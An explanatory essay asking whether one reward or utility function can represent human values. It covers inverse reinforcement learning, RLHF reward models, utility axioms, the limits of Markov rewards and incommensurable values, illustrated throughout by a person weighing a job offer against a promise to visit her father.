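# Can one reward or utility function represent human values?

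## What it means to represent values by one number

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what a person values from their behaviour, comparisons, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Most of this work produces a function that gives every outcome a single number as its score, and the system then plans or is trained to raise that score. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether a person's values fit into a single number. The question also matters in practice for value learning, because a system that maximises the number has no other information about what the person cares about.

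Researchers learn the score from data because they usually cannot write it down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an easy case, where a designer can award 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no obvious formula to program for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A system could instead copy what people do, but then it could at best match them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger hope, which is to learn a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system maximising it could do better for people than they would have done for themselves.

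The function comes in two forms. A utility function gives one number to each outcome or to each whole history of events, and the preferred option is the one with the higher expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. A reward function gives a number to each step of behaviour, and the system adds the numbers up over time, often discounting later ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the relation between the two as

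U(history) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s is the situation at each step and a the action taken in it. Not every utility function over histories breaks up into such a sum, and not every set of preferences fits a utility function in the first place; the conditions for both are a matter of mathematics.

Suppose Mara has been offered a better-paid job in another city. She has also promised her father that she will visit him every week. An AI assistant runs her calendar, mail and travel, and it must learn what she values before it can help her much with either the offer or the promise. It can watch what she does and ask her to compare options. There is a standard method for learning values from each of these sources of evidence.

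### Learning from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in a paper of 2000, goes from the behaviour back to the reward:

1. Record what the person did, and in which situations.
2. Assume that she was trying, more or less successfully, to get a high total reward.
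3. Take a candidate reward function, work out how someone maximising it would behave, compare that with the record, and adjust the function until the two agree as closely as possible.
4. Use the fitted function to plan, or to train a system, in situations that the record does not contain.

The words "more or less successfully" need a formula, because nobody behaves optimally all the time. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats as the standard model. The chance that the person picks option c is

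P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / (the sum of exp(β·U) over all the options)

where U(c) is the expected utility of the option. In a task with many steps, the expected total reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally takes the place of U. The parameter β stands for how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best.

Suppose an evening of paid overtime is worth 2 to Mara and an evening at home is worth 1. With β = 1 she takes the overtime 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%. The assistant has to infer the values from her choices. If it sees her take the overtime on 73 evenings out of 100, a gap in value of 1 with β = 1 fits the record as well as a gap of 1/3 with β = 3.

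Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices often assume instead that the person maximises exactly and that the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. Rawat and Rust show that this leads to the same formula for choice probabilities, under a common assumption about the unobserved part. So when Mara stays at home on the other 27 evenings, she may have slipped, or she may have slept badly and had a good reason that the assistant couldn't see. The formula is the same for both explanations, but the assistant should draw different lessons from them.

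The method can work at large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to reflect how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and they know of no larger published application of the method.

Behaviour alone cannot identify the one true reward function, because many functions fit the same record. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) adds the complication that people are often still finding out what they like, as when someone samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The paper studies a chooser whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. It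 proves that an observer can learn which action is best for such a person, but the observer has no general guarantee of recovering the sizes of the rewards. Mara has never lived in the other city, so her past evenings are weak evidence of how she would find it.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper is an early source for the modern method, which ChatGPT made famous. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

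The data are mostly pairs. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which reads the prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r, at the end. What connects the numbers to the annotator's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952 by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the chance that answer x beats answer y as

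P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. These match the figures for Mara's evenings because this is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β fixed at 1.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.05, and if it scores 3 points lower, the penalty is about 3.05, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences in reward. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward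 model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting version, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

How developers collect and use preference data affects what the number can represent. Annotators often grade how much better one answer is, on an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, but developers mostly reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert reports that Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. The labels usually come from humans, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language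 model directly on the pairs. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that such methods capture equivalent preference relationships from the data, so they still assume a single scale.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the comparisons are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Developers also pool the labels of many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the pooled score is not a neutral "human preference", since it depends on who the developers sampled and how they combined the answers. Mara's assistant avoids the pooling problem, and any remaining difficulty lies within one person, if it asks only her to compare plans, such as the new job with a visit every second week and her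 present job with a visit every week.

### How much a number means

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a classification of scales that people still use to describe how much information numbers carry. It sorts scales by which changes one can make to all the numbers without losing information about what they measure.

| Scale | What is meaningful | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
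| Nominal | Sameness | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on players' shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any change that preserves the order | School grades |
| Interval | Differences as well | Multiply by a positive number, then add any constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios as well | Multiply by a positive number | Temperature in Kelvin |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Converting 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 50, 68 and 86. The two steps are still equal, so comparisons of differences still hold. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, and on that scale 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5% hotter than 10.

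With letter grades, even the differences between the assigned numbers are arbitrary. If A, B, C and D are coded as 4, 3, 2 and 1, a student with two Bs averages 3 and a student with an A and a D averages 2.5. If the grades are coded as 10, 4, 3 and 1, which keeps their order, the student with an A and a D has the higher average, 5.5 to 4.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using this classification to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that it ignores decades of developments in data analysis. Value learning depends heavily on sums and averages, so we still need to answer the narrower question of which comparisons remain valid when the numbers change.

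Suppose Mara would most like to take a new job and continue her weekly visits, would next prefer to stay put, and would least like to take the job and have the visits lapse. If she takes the job, the visits are equally likely to continue or lapse. With scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the three outcomes, taking the job and staying have the same average score. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 favour taking the job, and scores of 3, 2.9 and 1 favour staying. All three sets preserve her ranking, so the ranking alone is not enough for an assistant to advise her about this gamble. The assistant also needs the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, which requires at least an interval scale.

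A Bradley–Terry score has a fixed unit but no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another, but doubling every score raises a 73% probability to 88%. Because the zero is arbitrary, a reward of 8 is not "twice as good" as a reward of 4.

### Prediction, judgement and training

Someone who says that one number can represent Mara's values may mean that it can predict what she chooses, that it can express what she judges to be better, or that it is a good thing to train an AI system on. People arguing about value learning easily switch from one of these claims to another.

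The claim about prediction is empirical, but it is empty if any utility function is allowed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence "explains" the purchases. The interesting version of the claim is that a utility function can predict choices that weren't used to construct it.

A number may pass that test and still fail to express what Mara judges better. The word "preference" obscures this difference because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, it can mean a disposition to choose something, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. If Mara skips visits when she is tired, a score fitted to her behaviour should predict the skipped visits, but she may still think on those evenings that she ought to have gone. In principle, the score could be entirely wrong about what she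 judges better, because behaviour alone does not rule out that a person reliably chooses what she thinks worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this result from work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An observer rejects that possibility because of what they already believe about people.

The distinction also matters outside AI. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and then simulated a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel. To forecast what people would buy, the estimated function only has to predict well. The study also concluded that most citizens would be better off, and that conclusion requires the function to track what is better for them.

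A number that predicts people's preferences well may still be a poor target for training. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert notes that developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but that this doesn't guarantee the good language model they want in the end. Christian and colleagues offer some evidence for this gap. They took ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public ranking, and had each one score every possible single-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed substantially, even between some models from the same developer. Most of those tokens look nothing like the answers that annotators compare, so the result does not show that the models disagree about ordinary text. But a system trained to raise its score can start producing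 unusual text, and a reward model's good record on ordinary comparisons is little assurance that it will score such text well.

Some people accept one of these claims and deny another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values, but they allow for reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Route planning is plausibly such a task. Someone else could believe that a utility function fits Mara's judgements perfectly and still refuse to let a system maximise an estimate of it. Mara might accept that a score predicts how she spends her weekends, doubt that it can rank a salary against a promise to her father, and still let the assistant use it to book her trains.

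## What preferences must be like to fit a utility or reward function

A score for Mara's options can estimate her utility function, well or badly, only if she has one, and that depends on the pattern of her preferences. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns allow a utility function. Reinforcement learning researchers have recently done the same for reward functions, which require stricter conditions. Some apparent problems with representing preferences by a single number are problems only for reward functions.

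### Four conditions for a utility function

If a person ranks every pair in a finite set of options (ties included) and her rankings never run in a circle, the options can be numbered from worst to best. These numbers are only ordinal, and as Mara's gamble on the visits showed, they aren't enough to decide between risky options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore also considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. They imposed four axioms on these preferences. The example for the independence axiom below comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

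| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent | Mara prefers the new job, or prefers staying, or doesn't mind which |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good to her as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she prefers tea to juice |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves her preference between them unchanged | If she prefers an apple to a banana, she prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same flip for a banana or chocolate |
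| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good to her as B | Some chance of the best outcome, with the worst one otherwise, is just as good to her as staying put |

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out having no view on how they compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers deny that rationality requires a view on every pair of options.

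The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose Mara prefers flat B to flat A, flat C to flat B, and flat A to flat C. If she lives in A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay, say, £50 to swap C for A. She is then back in A with £50 less, although she agreed to every swap.

Continuity seems wrong when the stakes are far apart, since many people would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of death. Someone who still rejects continuity may hold that one value has strict priority over another.

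Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. That is, if u represents her preferences, the only functions that also do so are those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any constant. These are the changes that an interval scale permits.

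### What "0.7" means

Mara faces three possible outcomes. In the best, she gets the new job and keeps up her visits. In the middle one, she stays where she is. In the worst, the employer withdraws the offer after she has moved away, and she loses both the job and the visits. We can choose the two ends of the scale freely, so we score the best outcome 1 and the worst 0.

To find the score for staying, offer her a gamble instead, with some chance of the job and otherwise the loss of both. At 95% she takes the gamble and at 30% she stays. By continuity there is a chance in between at which she is indifferent. Suppose it is 70%. Then

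u(staying) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The same method works for more complicated gambles. Suppose Mara has an even chance of getting the job or staying. She is indifferent between staying and a 70% chance of the job, so by independence, we can replace staying with that 70% chance. The gamble then amounts to an 85% chance of the job (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7) and a 15% chance of losing both. Any lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best one, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the larger chance. This is the main idea of the proof, which does not assume that Mara has the number 0.7 in her head or consults it.

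Replacing every score u with 2u + 3 gives the job a score of 5, staying 4.4 and losing both 3. Staying scores 70% as much as the job on the first scale and 88% as much on the second, so neither percentage measures how good staying is compared with the job. Her choices stay the same. For example, a gamble with a 60% chance of the job and a 40% chance of losing both has an expected score of 0.6 on the first scale, below the 0.7 for staying, and 4.2 on the second, below 4.4. On both scales, the improvement from losing both to staying is 70% of the improvement from losing both to the job (0.7 out of 1 on the first and 1.4 out of 2 on the second).

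We can't use the numbers to compare people either. If Mara's brother faced the same three outcomes and was indifferent at the same 70%, he would get the same scores. But she might be thrilled by the job while he merely disliked it less than the other two outcomes.

### Preferences that break independence

Independence is more controversial than it first appears. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard counterexample in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

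| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they see no reason to risk a certain $2,400 for an extra $100. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they may well win nothing in either case and the bigger prize seems worth the slightly lower chance. But L1 and L2 pay the same in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore that column, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4.

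In terms of utility, preferring L2 to L1 means, once the common part cancels, that

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and preferring L3 to L4 means that

0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.34 u($2,400)

No utility function satisfies both. These people seem to mind ending up with nothing when they could have had something for sure. That differs from ordinary caution about money, which a utility function can represent by rising more and more slowly as the sums grow. Such a function can favour a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million.

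That suggests we can make both preferences fit by giving a lower utility to winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 than to just winning nothing. The two are arguably different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that if the context of a choice changes how a person sees an option, the option's description should include that change. Redescribing the outcomes is reasonable here, although it will need limits.

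### From utilities to rewards

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, where the reward is a single number. Bowling and colleagues studied what preferences must be like for this to be true. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries on those histories.

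If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, one kind of reward is available immediately. Let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

When the rewards from all the steps are added up, everything cancels except the utility of the final history (taking the starting utility as zero), so maximising the total reward is the same as maximising utility. In this loose sense, Sutton's hypothesis needs only the classical axioms. But computing this reward requires remembering the entire history, whereas the standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

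Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. When the same step is added before any two futures, A and B, this axiom requires the difference in value between the two longer histories to be a fraction, γ, of the difference between A and B. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the added step, but not on A or B.

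The axiom can be stated entirely as indifference between gambles, without using numbers for utilities. The simplest case is γ = 1, where there is no discounting. Suppose A is a wonderful holiday, B is an ordinary week, and the extra step is a trip to the dentist. Mara can toss a coin between "dentist, then holiday" and "ordinary week", or between "dentist, then ordinary week" and "holiday". Either way she has the same chances of the holiday, the ordinary week and the dentist. The two gambles differ only in whether the dentist delays the holiday or the ordinary week, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. When γ is below 1, she would rather delay the ordinary week than the holiday, and the axiom adjusts the odds of the gambles to compensate.

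Given all five axioms, the utility of a history has the form

u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + γ(first step) × u(the rest)

which is the sum of discounted rewards from the previous section, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Mara's preferences determine the discount, so the designer has no freedom to choose it for convenience. The reward function is also more tightly fixed than a utility function. One can multiply all the rewards by a positive number, but adding a constant to each of them can change what the system does. Suppose one errand takes a single step and earns 2, and another takes two steps and earns 0.5 at each, without discounting. The first is better, by 2 to 1. Add 3 to every reward and the second wins, by 7 to 5, because it collects the bonus twice.

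The formula also implies that putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference in value between them, even to zero, but can never reverse their order. People's preferences often reverse in this way.

### The promise

On Wednesday Mara talks to her father and either promises to visit on Sunday or doesn't. On Sunday she either visits or skips. She sensibly prefers to visit if she promised, and to have the day to herself and see him another time if she didn't.

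Suppose a Markov reward represented them. What happened on Wednesday may affect the reward for Wednesday and the discount, but the reward for visiting on Sunday is the same number, r(visit), whatever she said on Wednesday. The reward for skipping is r(skip). Write γ₁ for the discount after a promise and γ₂ for the discount after none. Her preferences then require

r(promise) + γ₁ r(visit) > r(promise) + γ₁ r(skip)

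r(no promise) + γ₂ r(skip) > r(no promise) + γ₂ r(visit)

The rewards for Wednesday cancel. The first line then gives r(visit) > r(skip) and the second gives r(skip) > r(visit), so no Markov reward fits both. Rewarding Mara for making promises, or changing how much the future counts, would not remove the contradiction.

A utility function over whole histories has no such difficulty. For example:

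| Wednesday | Sunday | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Visit | 3 |
| No promise | Skip | 2 |
| No promise | Visit | 1 |
| Promise | Skip | 0 |

These are ordinary single numbers, and Mara can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms while holding the preferences they represent. The promise shows only that the number has to depend on more than the latest step. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that values can't fit on one scale. People sometimes say promises, debts and deserved punishments prove this, because in those cases how things came about matters as well as how they are.

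The fix is to include the missing information in the description of the latest step. If the assistant's description of Sunday includes whether a promise is outstanding, the reward can be 3 for visiting and 0 for skipping when there is a promise, and 1 for visiting and 2 for skipping when there isn't. With a reward of zero on Wednesday and no discounting, the totals match the table.

This works well as long as someone knows which facts about the past to record. A single entry for "promised" would be too crude for Mara's life. Her father may release her from the promise, or she may have promised the same Sunday to a friend, or she may have missed the last three visits and feel that she owes him this one. Recording the whole history would avoid having to choose which facts matter. But even if only one of ten possible events happens each day, there are ten billion different histories of ten days.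 The system would hardly ever meet the same situation twice, which makes it hard to learn from experience.

How serious this is depends on what the system takes as input. A chatbot's reward model receives the whole prompt along with the answer, so its input includes a promise made earlier in the same conversation but not one that Mara made on the phone.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The promise has the same structure as an example in an earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning system, Bob, by choosing a reward function. Alice might have in mind a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix what Bob does in each situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that could result. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward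 can convey.

In one case there are two situations and two actions, and Alice will accept any policy that uses a different action in each situation. If a reward made both acceptable policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each situation, because each action is used there by one of those policies. Bob could then use the same action twice and still act optimally, even though Alice wanted to exclude that. A more natural example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state is only its position, the state doesn't include the direction it has been moving.

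According to Bowling and colleagues, the two-action example violates temporal γ-indifference, as the promise example does. They note that later work by Abel and others fixes the problem by enlarging the state.

In another counterexample, which is harder to assess, Alice accepts only a policy that would take a particular action in a situation that Bob never reaches when he follows it. No reward can score this policy higher than one that differs only in that situation, because both lead to the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, on the view that goals concern what happens. That is reasonable for most tasks, but people do sometimes care about what someone would do. Mara may want an assistant that would refuse a stranger's request to forward her private mail, even if no stranger ever makes one.

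Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to check whether a task is inexpressible, which makes it possible to estimate how common such tasks are. For a given policy, one can calculate how often Bob should expect to be in each situation, counting later visits less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that situation. Each demand that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear programming algorithm can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. One only needs to compare each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in a single action.

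They ran this test on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function. The proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may be specific to these environments. The proportion rose when they relaxed the test to let acceptable policies differ in value, as long as they all had higher value than the unacceptable ones. Because the environments were tiny and artificial and the tasks were chosen at random, the proportions are weak evidence about human values, but they show that failures also occur outside a few contrived puzzles.

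When a suitable reward does exist, it may not be the obvious one. In a standard grid world with a goal square and a fire, where the robot sometimes slips sideways, the usual reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues wanted very cautious behaviour near the fire. A learning program trained on a reward they computed for this purpose soon behaved as they wanted, whereas the usual reward encouraged slightly different behaviour. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so whoever designs the reward needs to know where the robot or program will be working.

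### Caution, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, study kinds of task that people clearly care about, and they require a reward to rank all policies correctly. They set this demanding standard because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. If the reward only had to make one fixed policy optimal, and that policy depended only on the current situation, some Markov reward would always succeed, such as one that gives 1 for each action that follows the policy and 0 for any other. Requiring a correct ranking makes it easier to prove that no Markov reward fits a task, but it seems the right standard for systems that people actually train.

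How cautious someone should be about money can depend on how much they have already saved. Suppose the square root of Mara's total savings, in thousands of pounds, measures how much good they do her. She can take £4,000 for certain or a 50% chance of £10,000. If she has no savings, the certain sum gives her a utility of 2 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.58, so she should take the certain sum. If she already has £90,000, the certain sum gives 9.70 and the gamble 9.74, so she should gamble. A Markov reward that doesn't depend on her savings has to give the gamble the same value in both cases.

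Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no other reward per step adds up to the square root of the original total. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rules out all the standard formulas for caution in economics, including the square root.

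These preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, unlike those in Allais's lotteries, so the remedy is the same as for the promise. If the state includes Mara's savings, the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of her savings. Bowling and colleagues explain a related case the same way, in which a system is penalised for variable returns.

Skalse and Abate call tasks modal when they concern what is possible, whether or not it happens. Their example is the instruction that a system should always be able to return to where it started. The system needn't return, but it must avoid steps that would make returning impossible. Similarly, Mara might tell her assistant not to do anything about the new job that would stop her from going back to the old one. If the designer fully understands an environment, an ordinary reward can express this kind of task there by penalising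 each step from which there is no way back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They regard this as a serious limitation, since the point of reinforcement learning is to let a system act in environments that its designers don't know in advance.

This limitation comes from writing down the reward before knowing the facts, not from using one number. Skalse and Abate define a "modal reward function", which takes a description of how the environment works as an additional input and still returns a single number for each step. With this function, if the assistant learned that Mara's employer never rehires people who resign, it could give resigning a low score. Skalse and Abate also consider objectives that combine several rewards through thresholds, constraints or strict priorities,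 which raise a separate difficulty about adding values up.

### Whether some utility function fits any behaviour

All the repairs so far add detail to the description of an outcome or a situation: the regret at losing a sure thing, the promise, the savings. There is no obvious limit to how much detail can be added. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, gives the general argument that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other, so its behaviour is consistent with maximising utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* attributes to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah an example in which the agent is a creature that just twitches.

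Shah argued against the idea that any sufficiently rational AI system must pursue goals in a dangerous way, and the second of these essays disputes his conclusion. The observation he started from is correct whether or not his conclusion is, and it applies even to the money pump. If Mara swaps her flat three times and ends up in the same flat with £50 less, her behaviour is optimal under a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to everything else.

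But this function, like the one for the ten apples and two oranges in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, predicts nothing. Whether she pays for another round of swaps or refuses, we can write a function that ranks the resulting sequence highest.

The argument is also about behaviour, which shows only one choice on each occasion, whereas the theorem is about Mara's preferences between all the lotteries, including those nobody ever offers her. The theorem also assumes that an outcome keeps its utility from one lottery to the next. Once we decide what counts as the same outcome, some preferences fit a utility function and others don't. The preferences in Allais's example fit none if the outcomes are sums of money, but fit one if the outcomes include regret. If Mara has no preference between two options, describing the outcomes in more detail won't give her one and will only produce more pairs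 for her to rank.

The claim that people have utility functions is weaker when we describe outcomes in more detail. If outcomes are only flats and bank balances, and Mara prefers more money to less, the claim is false if she pays for a series of swaps that returns her to her original flat. If outcomes also include whether she keeps her promises, the claim rules out fewer of the things she might do on a Sunday, but it still helps the assistant predict her choices. After seeing her give up a concert to keep one promise, the assistant can predict that she will give up a less exciting film to keep a similar one. If outcomes include the whole history and the function can take any form, the claim rules out nothing she could do.

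Broome's principle helps decide which details belong in the description of an outcome. If Mara would say that having promised to visit is a reason to go, then a promised visit and an unpromised one are different outcomes to her. She would presumably not say that having already swapped flats twice is a reason to pay for a third swap. A detail should also improve predictions of choices the assistant hasn't yet seen. These tests can give different results. Mara's mood on a Sunday morning may predict very well whether she visits, although she wouldn't count it as a reason for or against going. Her mood is then useful for forecasting her weekends, but it is much less clear that it belongs in an account of her values.

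### Inconsistent people

Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have repeatedly shown that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win. On this view, inconsistent choices show that people make mistakes in pursuing their goals, but not whether the goals themselves fit a utility function.

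This reply answers much of the evidence well, including the visits that Mara skips when she is tired. It is less convincing when people stand by their choices. Many who prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 see nothing irrational in doing so, even though they find independence sensible in the abstract. To call their preferences a mistake, one needs a reason to think that independence governs what they care about, and the theorem can't provide that reason because it assumes independence. Bowling and colleagues state explicitly that their own result assumes goals that satisfy the axioms.

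Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward for a goal forces that goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask each time whether this is appropriate. As examples of goals that such a reward excludes, they mention attitudes to risk like those in Allais's lotteries, and values such as happiness and justice that some people think impossible to compare. They want researchers to consider other ways of describing goals too, without abandoning rewards, which have served the field well.

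Any system that learns values from people relies on an assumption about which departures from the axioms are mistakes, even if its designers never considered the question. If it treats every departure as a mistake, it will always find a utility function for Mara, even when she meant what she chose. If it treats every departure as a further preference and adds whatever detail is needed to make it fit, it will end up with something like the twitching creature's utility function.

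## Values without a common unit and options that cannot be ranked

Even if money and family are too different to measure in one unit, it doesn't follow that Mara can't rank the new job against staying. Many people find that inference natural, and she might use it to reject the completeness axiom. But it is being unable to rank the options that would rule out a utility function, not the lack of a common unit alone.

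### Ranking without a common unit

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that if the side of a square has length 1, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal. Today we have a number for the diagonal, √2, so Chang doesn't count this as a true case of incommensurability. The Pythagoreans could still rank the two lengths without a common unit, because they could see that the diagonal was longer.

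Values can also lack a common unit and still allow comparisons. Chang's example is justice and mercy, which plausibly have no common unit. A state's policy of punishing crimes proportionately still does more for its political legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. It is usually easy to rank a notable instance of one value, like the policy, above a nominal instance of another, like the warden's decision. Mara would take a job that tripled her salary and only required her to move one visit from Sunday to Saturday, even if she had no idea how many pounds a visit was worth.

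A person has a preferential gap between two options when they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Their preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one such gap. Incommensurable values make gaps more likely, but a person can also have a gap when only one value is involved. Some philosophers think that even pleasure has aspects that don't reduce to one another, such as the sharp rush of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach.

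Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit and "incomparable" for the failure of any comparison. She adds that two things can be comparable or incomparable only in some respect. The new job is clearly better for Mara's income and clearly worse for her father, but Mara finds it hard to say which option is better all things considered.

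Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes the weak claim that no single unit measures all values from the strong claim that no two values share a unit. A utility function puts everything on one scale, so even the weak claim seems to be a problem for it. Chang says that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, and Abel and colleagues say that a reward function can encode only goals that rule out both incommensurability and incomparability.

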